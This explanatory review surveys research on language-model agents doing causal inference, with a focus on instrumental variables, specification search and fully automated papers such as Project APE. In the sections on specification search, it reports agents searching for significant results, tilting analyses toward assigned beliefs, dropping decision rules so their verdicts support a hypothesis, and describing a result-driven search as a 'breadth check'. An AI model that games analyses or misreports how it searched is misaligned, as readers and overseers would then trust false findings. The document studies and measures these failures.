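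The task is also easier than proposing an instrument from scratch, because the instrument is already a column in the dataset and the question may hint at it. In one question, the model must estimate the effect of voting in one election on voting in the next among people "whose November 2007 turnout is changed by the study's experimental encouragement". This wording comes close to identifying the encouragement as the instrument.

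### Choosing a method and carrying it out

*CauSciBench*, by Acharya, Zhang and colleagues, reports a similar weakness in choosing designs. It uses more than 300 questions from published papers, textbooks and simulated scenarios. GPT-5-mini averaged 54 out of 100 for choosing the right method on data from real studies, and 82 on both the textbook and the simulated data. Models cannot have memorised newly simulated data, so familiarity alone doesn't explain the gap. Acharya and colleagues attribute it to the messier data and more complex designs of real studies.

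On real studies, the four OpenAI models with detailed results also chose the right controls only 49 to 55% of the time. Models tended to fall back on ordinary regression. *InterveneBench* (2026), a competing benchmark, criticises CauSciBench for supplying the data in advance and leaving out the earlier step of designing the assumptions.

A model can also choose a sensible design but carry it out incorrectly. In *CausalVerify*, Zhang, Parra and colleagues (2026) had seven models write code to analyse 100 simulated datasets and compared each result with a reference estimate from the same data. Of the 426 programs that ran without error, 15.5% gave either no usable estimate or one more than 50% away from the reference. The failure rate for instruments was 13.8%. The reference for instruments is the two-stage least squares estimate, which, Zhang and colleagues note, "does not validate the exclusion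 restriction".

In a second experiment, nine models read descriptions of 23 published studies, seven of which used instruments. The descriptions left out the name of the method and any claim that its assumptions held. Each model committed to a design before writing code to apply it to simulated data structured like the study's. The estimate and standard error both matched the reference in 15.0% of runs. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the model's design with a reference design, this rose to 51.5%. The reference design came with instructions about units and standard errors, so better design choices account for only part of the improvement.

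In the same experiment, the design scores depended heavily on the grading rules. In the first round, only 12.3% of the designs had no critical mismatch with the reference. The figure rose to 74.9% after Zhang and colleagues removed mismatches on points that the descriptions had not settled. Language model agents graded the designs under the authors' rulings, and agents from the Claude family had also built the references.

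Using one model to check another can fail when both make the same mistake. In an earlier trial, GPT-4o and a DeepSeek model misspecified a regression discontinuity analysis in the same way, and both returned 5.075 when the reference estimate was 1.428. An overseer who took their agreement as confirmation would have accepted an estimate about three and a half times the reference value.

### Scores for newer models

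Most of these tests used models that are no longer the strongest available. IV Co-Scientist reports results for GPT-4o, o3-mini, QwQ and two versions of Llama 3.1, and CausalReasoningBenchmark reports results only for GPT-5.3. CauSciBench's models include GPT-4o, o3 and GPT-5-mini, and the main CausalVerify experiments include models up to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6. The error rates therefore shouldn't be read as estimates for the best current models.

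In *ACED*, Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. They simulated systems such as greenhouses and hospital wards and gave the variables realistic names but random causal roles, so that remembered facts would be little help. Each agent had 15 experiments to find out why a system's output had fallen and recommend a fix. GPT-6 Astra both found an adequate fix and correctly explained the cause in 43% of cases, compared with 32% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 17% for Claude Opus 5.5.

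In ACED's "instrument only" problems, the cause is hidden and only one setting affects it. GPT-6 Astra found an adequate fix in 83% of these cases, Claude Opus 5.5 in 65% and GPT-6.1 Sol in 61%. But the agents could find the right setting by changing it and observing what happened. An analyst with only observational data cannot do this, so the scores are weak evidence of how well these models judge exclusion.

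Another test, CausalDS, includes questions that the available data cannot settle and gives credit for declining to answer them. According to AI Accelerator Institute's *The causality test that humbled six AI agents*, Claude Opus 4.8 came first among six agents and passed 82.4% of the test. This overall figure doesn't show how often the model recognised an unanswerable question. Recognising such questions helps an agent that proposes instruments, but the agent would still have to judge whether an untestable assumption is plausible.

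### Recall or judgement

A model could do well on a test of famous instruments by remembering what researchers have written about them. Zečević and colleagues raised this concern more broadly in 2023, when they called language models "causal parrots" and argued that the models recite causal facts from their training data without performing causal inference (recounted in Roy and Parbhoo, 2026, *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape*). When researchers later asked seventeen models to infer causes from statements about correlations, the models did little better than chance. Models trained for the task did well until the researchers renamed the variables.

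Current models can draw causal conclusions from evidence, at least when they can run experiments, which contradicts the strongest version of the parrot argument. In another part of ACED, agents answered causal questions and made decisions after requesting data or running experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 got 94% right in its best configuration, compared with 49% on a larger set of similar questions without access to data.

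Recall can still inflate scores on familiar material. In *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks*, Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4 on causal graphs, which are diagrams with arrows from causes to effects. Given only the name and variables of three small, well-known graphs, GPT-4 reproduced every arrow, but it reproduced none on four graphs published after its training data ended. In the same paper, a method that builds graphs by questioning a language model scored 0.93 out of 1 on a famous graph and 0.54 on a new graph about Alzheimer's disease.

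Recall may not account for the whole difference. The five experts behind the Alzheimer's graph disagreed substantially, and the final version kept the arrows that at least two of them had drawn, so even a model with good judgement might not match that graph closely.

Other studies have found less evidence of memorisation. *DMCD* (2026) tested a similar method after replacing the variable names with neutral labels and rewording their descriptions, and found no evidence that memory explained its results. *Schema-Guided LLM Verification and Conflict Resolution between LLM-Based and Data-Driven Causal Discovery* (2026) asked models to list the variables in six standard graphs. The models recalled many of the variables in one graph and few in the other five, but according to the paper this cannot rule out earlier exposure. The risk evidently varies between tests, so each one needs to be checked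 for memorisation.

The tests of instruments have the same weakness as these studies of causal graphs. The sample question shown by Acharya and colleagues uses Card's study of college proximity, with the published estimate of 0.132 as the answer. A model that has memorised the study could give the instrument and the estimate without any reasoning about college proximity. Similarly, a critic that rejects rain as an instrument may only be repeating researchers' criticism of it.

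An economist's comments on IV Co-Scientist support this suspicion. The economist, whom Sheth and colleagues consulted, found the critics' reasoning generally sound but noticed that the accepted and rejected instruments often did not differ in validity. The accepted ones tended to be broader and less debated, while the rejected ones were more specific and often had known criticisms. For the effect of sanitation on child mortality, for example, GPT-4o's critics accepted investment in sewers and rejected the schedule on which a sanitation subsidy reached different areas. A government that can afford sewers can probably afford clinics too, which would violate independence. A rollout schedule can also have problems, but governments sometimes set one almost at random.

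If the critics work mainly by recalling published objections, they will be least reliable for new instruments, which nobody has had a chance to criticise and for which researchers most need help. Failures on famous instruments are therefore more informative than successes. A model that proposes rain as an instrument despite the published criticism probably needs a separate critic for unfamiliar instruments too. Rejecting rain doesn't show whether a model can detect a flaw that nobody has written about.

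A better test would use instruments whose flaws came to light only after the model's training data ended, as Srivastava and colleagues did with causal graphs. Researchers could also invent a town, describe its schools and employers in detail, and include a way for the instrument to affect earnings other than through schooling. The exclusion restriction would then be false by design, and the model would have to infer this from the description.

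## Controlled experiments on specification search by agents

An agent that judges every assumption competently can still mislead if it tries many analyses and reports only one. This is specification search, where a specification is a particular choice of variables, sample and statistical model. In the classic critique, *Let's Take the Con Out of Econometrics* (1983), the economist Edward Leamer argued that economists ran many regressions and published the few that suited them, so readers could not tell how uncertain the results were. He showed that the answer to whether executions deter murder depended heavily on which control variables a researcher believed were essential.

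The search need not be deliberate. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken pointed out in 2013 that a researcher who runs only one analysis has the same problem if different data would have led to a different analysis. They called this the "garden of forking paths". In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) give the example of an agent that studies a minimum wage increase and reports the effect on teenagers or on adults, whichever looks larger.

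They also give a numerical example in which an agent reports analysis A with probability 1 − p, where p is A's p-value (the probability of a result at least as extreme if there were no effect), and otherwise reports analysis B. If there is no effect, p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so the agent reports A half the time overall but almost always when p is small. As a result, a test with a nominal 5% false-positive rate finds an effect in 9.75% of the cases where the agent reports A.

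### When the search covers assumptions

Suppose schooling has no effect on earnings and an agent runs 20 independent, valid analyses, each with a 5% chance of a significant result. The probability of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 0.64. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of analyses. Here the threshold falls from 0.05 to 0.0025, which lowers that probability to about 0.05.

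Now suppose the agent tries 20 different instruments, and each has a direct effect on earnings. Each reduced form then differs from zero even though schooling has no effect on earnings. If each instrument has a 20% chance of giving a significant result, the probability of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.8²⁰, or 0.99. In the college example with 40,000 people, even a direct effect of just under 0.6% of earnings would give a 20% chance.

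| | 20 valid analyses | 20 invalid instruments | The same instruments, four times the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that each is significant at 5% | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.61 |
| Chance of at least one, uncorrected | 0.64 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Chance of at least one, with Bonferroni | 0.05 | 0.44 | 0.99 |

The correction fails for invalid instruments because it accounts only for significant results that arise by chance, and a direct effect produces them systematically. It also leaves the estimate at β + γ/π. Selecting the most significant result can make the bias worse, because that result will often come from an instrument with a large direct effect. These figures assume that the instruments are independent of one another. Twenty similar instruments would give the agent fewer separate chances of a significant result.

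### Agents that start with a belief

The most detailed experiment on how agents search for specifications took its main question from a study of human researchers. In that study, dozens of teams analysed the same international survey data to find out whether immigration affects public support for the welfare state. Teams that opposed immigration tended to find that it reduces support, and teams that favoured it tended to find the opposite.

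In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave the question to agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6. They included a short paragraph in each agent's instructions stating a belief for or against immigration, then told the agent to analyse the data rigorously, without asking for a particular result. They did the same for coffee and health, social media and teenagers' mental health, and gut bacteria and body weight. For each of the four questions, they ran 20 agents with each of two opposing beliefs, for a total of 160 runs.

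Each agent worked in ten rounds. In every round it fitted ten specifications, recorded the results and its reasons, and used them to plan the next round. At the end it chose one of its 100 specifications as its main finding.

On immigration, the two groups of agents differed by an average of 2.0 percentage points in their estimates of how much support for welfare changes when immigrants' share of the population rises by one point. The gap between the human teams was 2.8 percentage points, so the agents reproduced 72% of it by the paper's calculation. Beliefs also moved the agents' results apart on the other three questions. The immigration gap was similar when Miao and colleagues switched to GPT-5.4 running in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and when they required every agent to estimate the same quantity.

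They then shuffled the immigration figures among the roughly 107 combinations of country and survey year, which broke any real link with welfare attitudes. The agents still disagreed in the direction of their beliefs, with a gap of 0.008, two-fifths of the original. The survey covers about 152,000 people, but each immigration measure takes only about 107 values, so an agent that tries 100 specifications can easily find chance associations in either direction.

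The logs show that agents with opposing beliefs got nearly identical results in the first round. The gap widened over the next nine rounds as they explored different specifications, and it widened again when each agent selected its main finding. Exploration and selection both contributed substantially on all four questions. An overseer who prevented an agent from choosing its main finding would therefore remove only part of the bias.

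Two agents with opposing beliefs made different identification assumptions after finding much the same small negative association between immigration and support for welfare. The anti-immigration agent treated the association as evidence that immigration reduces support, which assumes that countries with high and low immigration are otherwise comparable. The pro-immigration agent suspected that countries with many immigrants differ in other ways and decided to compare each country with itself over time, which assumes that nothing else affecting welfare attitudes changed in step with immigration. Both choices can be defended, but each agent chose the assumption that suited its belief.

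The choice of immigration measure mattered even more. Specifications that used the number of immigrants already in a country mostly gave negative estimates, while those that used recent migration were more likely to give positive ones. Pro-immigration agents had about twice the odds of using recent migration that anti-immigration agents had.

The beliefs may have had more influence than a single paragraph normally would. Each agent was told to recall its perspective before every round, and agents with the opposing personas were also told to trust their own judgement about which findings were most credible and important.

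### What the reviewers judged

Miao and colleagues checked whether the opposing conclusions came from bad statistics. An AI agent first audited each final analysis and repaired its inference method where necessary. A different model, GPT-5.4, then judged whether each analysis had any error serious enough that a reader should not trust the estimate. GPT-5.4 passed 137 of the 160 analyses (86%), at similar rates for opposing beliefs. The gaps reported above come from analyses that passed.

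Reviewers with PhD-level statistical training rated 40 of the analyses, three reviewers to each. A majority of reviewers passed 31 of the 40, or 78%. But the reviewers often disagreed, with an average agreement of 0.30 on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The AI reviewer matched the human majority on 28 of the 40, or 70%. Two reviewers who each passed three-quarters of the analyses at random would agree on about 62%, so the 70% match is weak support for substituting the AI reviewer for human ones.

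The review also did not assess whether the analyses' causal assumptions were plausible, which is the most important question for identification. Reviewers were instructed not to fail an analysis for limitations that any reasonable analysis of the same observational data would share, such as hidden differences between countries. An analysis could therefore pass even if the reviewer thought its estimate was probably not a causal effect. The high pass rate suggests that most analyses used acceptable methods, but it is little evidence that their assumptions were plausible.

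Reviewers could not see the search either, because they received a structured summary of only one of the 100 specifications, much like the description in a published article. Each run took about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68, so a researcher who disliked the first answer could cheaply ask for another.

### How unusual is the reported result?

Miao and colleagues propose a statistic called the m-value to make such searches visible. A p-value keeps the analysis fixed and asks how often new data would give a result at least as extreme. The m-value keeps the data fixed and asks how often another acceptable analysis would. If t₀ is the reported result and T is the result of an analysis drawn at random from a reference set, then

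m = 2 × min{P(T ≤ t₀), P(T ≥ t₀)}.

For immigration, agents with pro-immigration, anti-immigration and neutral instructions generated the reference set. They produced more than 6,000 specifications, of which 4,392 passed the AI review, at a total cost of about $100. The middle 95% of these had z-statistics (the estimate divided by its standard error) between −5.3 and 2.9, so the same data could support a strongly significant negative effect or a significant positive one.

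Miao and colleagues then computed m-values for 897 specifications from the human teams. If these were typical of the reference set, about 5% would have an m-value below 0.05, but 13.5% did. The researchers attribute the excess to selective reporting. It could also be because people used methods that agents rarely try, since about a fifth of the human specifications came from model families that the agents never used.

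The m-value depends on who supplies the reference set. Gunsilius and colleagues point out that adding agents with an extreme anti-immigration persona could make a previously unusual negative result look ordinary without any change to the result or the data.

A more basic problem with instruments is that a reference set can share a false assumption. Suppose the true return to schooling is 0.10, and most instruments that agents propose bias the estimate upward by 0.05. An estimate of 0.15 would then fall in the middle of the distribution and get a high m-value, while an estimate of 0.10 from a valid instrument would look like the product of a selective search.

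### Why the studies disagree about framing

Other experiments found that a stated belief made little difference. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) gave the same immigration question to two newer models, Opus 4.7 in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code and GPT-5.5 in Codex. They ran each agent 20 times with each version of the prompt. They distinguished the agent's design choices, such as controls and samples, from its verdict, which is its written conclusion on whether the evidence supports the hypothesis.

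Telling the agents that they believed immigration strongly reduces support changed some of their design choices but not their average estimates. The number of runs that reached a supportive verdict rose from two to five for Claude Code and from three to four for Codex, but these increases could easily be due to chance.

An explicit instruction to select results favouring the hypothesis had a much larger effect on Claude Code. Its supportive verdicts rose from two of 20 runs to 18 of 20, while Codex's rose only from three to five. Claude Code's estimates hardly changed, and it mostly reached the supportive verdicts without openly lowering its standards. Under the neutral prompt, some of its plans set a rule in advance for supporting the hypothesis, such as significant negative estimates for at least four of six outcomes. With the instruction, 12 of the 20 plans set no rule, and at least ten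 of those 12 runs ended in a supportive verdict.

This matters for instruments because a claim that the exclusion restriction is plausible is more like a conclusion than an estimate. In the immigration study, an overseer could at least check Claude Code's conclusion against its table of coefficients, but a written defence of an instrument has no such table to check it against.

Gunsilius and colleagues tested whether the choice of model explains the disagreement by rerunning the immigration experiment of Miao and colleagues with the same prompts and a corrected version of the data. They reproduced the original result with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Thirteen of 18 anti-immigration agents reported significant negative effects, and nine of 19 pro-immigration agents reported significant positive effects. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, no agent on either side reported a significant result that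 matched its belief. Changing the model was enough to remove the effect, so the 72% figure should not be applied to current agents.

In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) found that stronger framing had a large effect on agents' conclusions. They ran 4,946 analyses with four models on three datasets, covering red cards in football, the effect of AI assistance on programming time, and television news and political views. All the agents working on a dataset had to estimate the same quantity. The prompts ranged from scepticism about the hypothesis to open encouragement to search for support. The share of analyses supporting the hypothesis differed by 34 to 66 percentage points between those two extremes, depending on the dataset.

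An AI auditor screened the runs and passed 3,303 of them, or 67%. It rejected more than half of the runs in which analysts were encouraged to search for support, compared with about 22% of the others. Screening removed many of the more aggressive analyses, but large differences remained among those that passed. The auditor may also have been too lenient with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had the lowest rejection rate. Bertran and colleagues describe the auditor as distinct from the analysts, but they list Sonnet 4.5 in both roles.

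*Do Claude Code and Codex P-Hack?* (Asher, Malzahn and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents would turn a null result into a significant one. Across 640 sessions, two coding agents analysed data from four published political science studies, each with a different research design and little or no effect. *Reporting Under Pressure* (Balani and Panda, 2026) summarises the main findings. Estimates stayed stable under ordinary prompts, and the agents refused direct requests for significant results, calling them scientific misconduct. Under some other framings, the agents complied and searched systematically for larger estimates. Estimates grew most in the designs that left the analyst the most choices.

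| Study | Models or agents | Framing | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miao and colleagues | Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 | A belief, recalled before every round | Estimates moved towards the belief |
| Gunsilius and colleagues, rerun | Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6-Luna | The same | No significant results matching the belief |
| Alizadeh and colleagues | Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 | A belief, stated once | Some design choices, but not average estimates |
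| Alizadeh and colleagues | Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 | Instruction to favour the hypothesis | Verdicts, mainly for Claude Code |
| Bertran and colleagues | Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5, two Qwen3 models | From scepticism to open encouragement to search | Support differed by 34 to 66 points |
| Asher and colleagues | Claude Code, Codex | Increasing pressure for significance | Estimates, but only under some framings |

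Much of the disagreement comes from what the researchers asked the agents to do. A belief influences an agent less than an instruction to find support, and the largest differences reported by Bertran and colleagues involve such instructions. The form of the answer probably matters too. Miao and colleagues made each agent pick one specification from 100, so a small preference could have a large effect on the choice. Alizadeh and colleagues averaged over all the models in each run, so a tendency to favour one result would mostly appear in the verdict. The age of the language models is the only explanation that a rerun has isolated, and it accounts for the fading effect of beliefs but explains little about the effect of explicit instructions.

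### Searching without a belief

Newer agents may ignore an assigned belief and still search for significance. Gunsilius and colleagues created 100 datasets from an imaginary trial of an employment programme with 2,000 participants, in which the programme had no effect on anything. They asked GPT-6-Luna to provide a compelling, defensible finding to motivate the team's next study, explain its choice, and discuss how exploratory the finding was. Its code ran on 99 of the datasets, and it reported a significant result for 97 of them.

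The trial had nine outcomes, each measured on two dates. If the 18 measurements were independent, testing each once would give at least one significant result about 60% of the time. A rate of 98% suggests that the agent also varied other choices, such as the controls or the groups of participants. On similar data with no effects, GPT-6.1 Sol reported a significant result 88% of the time and Claude Opus 5.5 did so 54% of the time.

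Agents sometimes correct their p-values for the number of analyses they ran. Gunsilius and colleagues found that this doesn't solve the problem, because an agent decides which analyses to count after seeing the data. An agent can also misdescribe its search. In a separate test on the immigration data, GPT-6-Luna tried six outcomes and called this a "breadth check, not a result-driven decision". It then reported the outcome with "the clearest negative estimate". The request came from a fictional pro-immigration think tank, so the agent seems to have been looking for a strong result rather than one that would please its client.

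To measure this kind of selection, Gunsilius and colleagues run the agent again on many smaller random samples of the data. They record how often it picks the original analysis when that analysis looks at least as favourable as it did the first time, and how often it picks it overall. The ratio of the two is the selection multiplier, λ, and the corrected p-value is

corrected p = p × λ.

In the immigration test, the original p-value was 0.0123 and λ was 2.42, which gives a corrected p-value of about 0.030. The result's m-value was 0.23, so it looked fairly typical among other agents' analyses. A result can be typical in this way even when selection accounts for part of its significance.

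With 640 repeat runs per dataset, the correction reduced false positives in the imaginary trial from 98% to 5.1%. It also makes real effects harder to find. In a version of the trial where the programme raised employment, the corrected test detected an effect 49.5% of the time, compared with 78.8% for a test of employment chosen in advance.

The correction works only if the original test would be valid without selection, and an invalid instrument breaks this condition. When schooling has no effect but the instrument directly raises earnings, small p-values occur too often even for an agent that tries one instrument and reports it whatever the result. Such an agent has a λ of 1, so the correction would leave its p-value unchanged.

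### From specifications to instruments

The agents in these experiments mostly chose among outcomes, measures, samples, controls and statistical models, using data that the researchers supplied. None of the experiments let them search freely over instruments. IV Co-Scientist let agents propose instruments, but Sheth and colleagues didn't test whether a desired result influenced the choice. Extending the findings on specification search to identification assumptions is therefore an inference.

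Instruments may be more vulnerable to specification search than other designs. Asher and colleagues found the most inflation where the design left the most choices, and an agent that can choose its instrument has one more choice to make. In research by humans, Brodeur and colleagues found that the excess of barely significant results was particularly bad in papers that use instruments.

On the other hand, each new instrument needs data and a separate argument, so a hundred instruments are harder to produce than a hundred regressions. Readers may also examine an unfamiliar instrument more closely than an unfamiliar set of controls. That scrutiny helps only if the reader finds the flaw, and it helps less when an agent can discard instruments with poor-looking arguments and present only the best one. A log of the search would list the discarded instruments, but it would not show the remaining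 instrument's direct effect on the outcome.

Results from Balani and Panda suggest that reporting a failed check can protect a model's conclusion from the user's framing. They gave a language model summaries of statistical results in 480 trials and varied how the user asked for an interpretation. When the user demanded harsh criticism, the model doubted a genuine effect in 97% of responses, according to an AI judge. But when a result was due to confounding and the summary included a check it had failed, the model's factual conclusion stayed the same in all 120 responses, across all four framings. The data rarely provide such a warning when an instrument has a small direct effect on the outcome.

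## What agents assume when they write whole studies

Some agents now carry out an entire study, from choosing the question to writing the paper. Researchers can observe which assumptions these agents make outside of tests and how many papers they can produce, but not how often their conclusions are true, because nobody knows the true effects of the policies they study. The main public collection of such papers comes from Project APE (Autonomous Policy Evaluation), which the economist David Yanagizawa-Drott launched at the University of Zurich's Social Catalyst Lab.

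### How Project APE produces a paper

According to *Project APE*, a summary of the lab's own methodology page, Claude Code generates ideas, fetches real data from public sources, writes the analysis code, and drafts and revises the paper. If the data for an idea are unavailable, it is supposed to move to another question rather than invent data. Eleven models from seven providers rank ideas, review drafts and audit code.

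People had some say in at least the early papers. Big Muddy Blog's *An end to end AI pipeline for policy evaluation papers* (2026) examined the project's files in February and found that, before each paper, a user answered questions about the policy area, the identification method, whether to use modern or historical data, and how much risk to take.

Each draft goes through an advisor review by several models working separately, a check of any theory, reviews of the figures and prose, a simulated referee report, and a revision. Other checks scan the code for fabricated data and test whether the results replicate. A paper that fails these checks receives extra losses in the tournament described below.

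None of these stages requires a model to check the identification assumption against outside facts. A reviewing model may remember a relevant fact, or a referee report may raise the right objection. But Angrist and Krueger's quarter-of-birth study would have passed the integrity checks easily, since its data were real and others could reproduce its results. *Project APE* (2026), an entry in a catalogue of research systems, quotes the lab's warning that the papers "should not be used for evidence-based policy making".

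### What the tournament rewards

APE enters its papers in a tournament against published articles, including some from the *American Economic Review*. A language model compares two papers without being told which one an agent wrote, then again in the opposite order. The tournament uses the results to compute ratings like those of chess players.

The collection grew from 264 papers in mid-February 2026 to 1,000 by 13 April, or about 12 a day. In February the agents' papers won 3.5% of their matches against human papers. Personal Learnings' *Scott's Mixtape*, a digest of the economist Scott Cunningham's newsletter, gives figures of 4.7% to 7.6% from early March. The project used Gemini 3 Flash as its judge in February and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite by April, so win rates from different months may not be comparable.

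Zampa (2026) collected the April ratings in *Following the Crowd*. The 41 human papers averaged 1,743 points on the Elo scale, and the 981 agent-written papers with usable ratings averaged 1,263. Under the usual Elo formula, a paper 480 points behind its opponent should win about 6% of the time, which fits the win rates.

According to Zampa, the judge's instructions reward new questions that challenge conventional wisdom, credible identification even when the result is null, and openness about limitations. They penalise weak identification, violated assumptions, failed placebo tests and shallow analysis. A placebo test applies the method where the effect should be zero, such as the years before a law took effect.

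These criteria are sensible, but the judge has to apply them to what the paper reports. It can penalise a failed placebo test only if the paper includes it, and a violated assumption only if the violation is evident from the text or from the judge's prior knowledge. An agent that revises its paper to satisfy reviewers can therefore benefit from leaving out a failed test. Some of the published papers may also have been in the judge's training data, as Zampa points out, which could inflate their ratings.

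Yanagizawa-Drott planned to have people evaluate a sample of 1,000 papers. That would show whether the model judge's preferences match those of human readers. For the identification assumptions, though, it would measure only how plausible they seem, as Han's survey of nine economists did.

### The designs agents choose

Agents rarely seem to use instruments when they can choose the design. In *AI One-Shot Papers*, Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026) counted 592 APE papers in March. By the papers' own descriptions, 64.2% used difference-in-differences or an event study, a closely related design that traces effects year by year, and 20% used regression discontinuity. If each paper has one main design, at most 94 relied mainly on instruments or any other design.

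Human economists use a wider mix of methods. About 74% of the APE papers mention difference-in-differences at least three times, while only about 35% of the National Bureau of Economic Research's working papers in applied microeconomics mention it at all. Goldsmith-Pinkham worries that the method looks mechanical but takes a good deal of judgement to use well.

The comparison probably overstates how unusual the agents are. Every APE paper evaluates a policy, and difference-in-differences suits policies that some places adopt and others don't. The public datasets that agents can download often record outcomes by state and year, which also favours this design. Users could also specify the method at the start, so they may have made some of the choices themselves.

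To study how the papers present their results, Cunningham extracted all 651 that existed in late March and had OpenAI's GPT-4o classify them. He says in the opening of his post, reproduced in Digital Humanities Now's *Claude Code 35*, that he wanted to learn what rhetoric agents think humans consider proper for such findings. He also describes the papers as written without human guidance, which is hard to reconcile with the questions that users answered in February.

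Difference-in-differences was the most common method here too. The papers usually named what they were estimating, most often the average effect on the places or people that received the policy. They also included the kinds of figures and tables economists use, without being asked. Many used a method by Callaway and Sant'Anna, which handles policies that start in different places at different times by comparing each adopter only with places that have not yet adopted. Others used two-way fixed effects, an older regression that can give wrong estimates in this situation because it also uses earlier adopters as a comparison group.

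In a later post, *Claude Code 45*, Cunningham (2026) describes the agents as cautious and honest about their findings, with code that others can rerun. He rates their overall production process as somewhat better than a typical human researcher's. He thinks research designs work like genres, each with its own beats and exhibits. An agent that has learned the genre can supply the expected defence of parallel trends whether or not the trends would have been parallel, so a conventional defence gives an overseer little evidence that they would have been.

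### A retracted finding about test statistics

Cunningham's post on the 651 papers originally reported signs that the agents had p-hacked, or chosen analyses because they gave statistically significant results. He later retracted the claim because rounding had produced the pattern.

Rounding can make results look selectively reported when an analyst reconstructs test statistics from published tables. Suppose a table gives an estimate of 0.02 with a standard error of 0.01, a ratio of 2.00. The unrounded numbers might be 0.016 and 0.014, which give a ratio of 1.14. When many tables report two decimal places, ratios pile up at 2.00, just above the conventional threshold of 1.96. Kranz and Pütz raised the same problem with the evidence on human papers.

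This evidence therefore doesn't settle whether APE's agents search for significant results. A distribution of test statistics with no bunching just above 1.96 would not have shown that their assumptions hold, because a failure of parallel trends biases the estimates without causing such bunching.

### One assumption, made 150 times

Cunningham's own experiment on the minimum wage shows more closely how agents treat an identification assumption. He gave agents American data on employment and minimum wages by state and year, along with a summary of a practitioner's guide to difference-in-differences. In the first round, he told 150 agents to use Callaway and Sant'Anna's method to estimate the effect of minimum wage increases on employment, and let them choose the outcome, the years and the control variables.

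Of the 150, 97% chose teenage employment as the outcome, and none used control variables. All of them therefore assumed unconditional parallel trends, meaning parallel trends without adjusting for differences between the states.

The obvious rival explanation is that teenage employment would have changed differently in states that raise their minimum wage even without the increase. Suppose teenage employment falls from 36% to 35% in those states and rises from 32% to 33% elsewhere. The estimated effect is −1 − 1 = −2 percentage points. This estimate is right only if employment in the states that raised the minimum wage would also have risen by one point without the increase, which nobody can observe.

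| What would have happened in the raising states without the increase | True effect | Estimate | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment rises by 1 point, as it did elsewhere | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| Employment falls by 1 point because more teenagers stay in school | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| Employment rises by 2 points because the local economy is growing faster | −3 | −2 | +1 |

The bias is the difference between how much the two groups' outcomes would have changed without the policy. Cunningham observes in another post that this is itself a difference-in-differences, but one that uses outcomes nobody can see.

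The usual evidence for parallel trends is a plot showing that the two groups moved together in earlier years. The plot is evidence against differences that were already under way, such as a long decline in teenage work that was steeper in some states. It is weaker evidence against differences that begin when the law does. Legislators may wait for a strong economy before raising the minimum wage, for example, or pass other labour laws in the same session, so someone has to check what else those states did that year.

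Leaving out controls was not necessarily a mistake. If the two groups of states have the same mix of some characteristic, a control for it is unnecessary. Callaway and Sant'Anna's method also works poorly with controls when the data contain few treated units. For each adoption year, the common form of the method fits a separate model of which states adopt the policy. A rule of thumb, which Cunningham takes from Peduzzi and colleagues, requires about ten adopters per control variable in each model. Few years have ten states raising their minimum wage for the first time, so an agent might reasonably avoid controls when using this method.

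Even so, the agreement among 150 agents is not evidence of whether the trends were parallel. An overseer who saw the same agent make the same assumption in many runs would learn about the agent's tendencies and the constraints of the method. The estimates varied, mainly because the agents chose different years, but that variation did not test the shared assumption.

In another of Cunningham's exercises, 15 agents analysed a Brazilian dataset using five software packages for the same method. They agreed on the comparison group and the base period but chose different control variables. The difficulty was deciding whether a variable was a confounder or a mediator, through which the policy has its effect. One estimate was about 11 times another. The standard deviation across the estimates was 0.442, while the average reported standard error was 0.185, so the reported errors left out most of the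 disagreement. Some of the spread came from the software, since different packages handle the same controls differently.

In the second round of the minimum wage experiment, Cunningham let new agents choose among three methods. Those primed with studies that found job losses moved towards two-way fixed effects and more negative estimates, which is consistent with the experiments on framing.

### Familiar topics score better

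Zampa tested whether agents write better papers on topics that economists have already studied heavily. He collected about 1.67 million economics abstracts published since 2000 and used a language model to turn each one, along with each APE abstract, into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. He then scored each APE paper by how closely it resembled its 100 nearest neighbours:

S = (1/100) × Σ exp((s − 1)/τ)

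Here s is the similarity between the paper and a neighbour, with 1 meaning identical, and τ controls how fast the weight falls as similarity declines. At τ = 0.10, an identical abstract adds 1 to the sum, one with a similarity of 0.8 adds about 0.14, and one with a similarity of 0.6 adds about 0.02. A high score means the literature contains many papers similar to this one.

Among the agents' papers, a score one standard deviation higher went with 45 more Elo points (95% confidence interval 7 to 83), enough to beat an otherwise equal paper about 56% of the time. The effect is small next to the 480-point gap between agents' and human papers, but it stayed positive for every value of τ that Zampa tried. Among the human papers, the same difference in score went with 11 more points (95% confidence interval −34 to 56).

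Zampa thinks the most likely reason is that agents do better work where their training data contain many similar studies. The judge may also rate papers on familiar topics higher. If so, human papers on familiar topics might benefit as well, but 41 papers are too few to tell. The difference between the two slopes was statistically significant with the project's more conservative rating but not with the Elo ratings. The human papers also come from leading journals, so they include no weak papers on obscure topics.

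Agents may propose less reliable identification assumptions in settings that few people have written about. An agent that studies the minimum wage can draw on decades of argument about which states make good comparisons. An agent that studies a fishing subsidy in a small country may have little beyond the dataset and a general template, even though the assumption depends just as much on local facts. Zampa's result is consistent with this concern but does not test it, because tournament scores combine identification with everything else the judge rewards in a paper.

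### Genes as instruments

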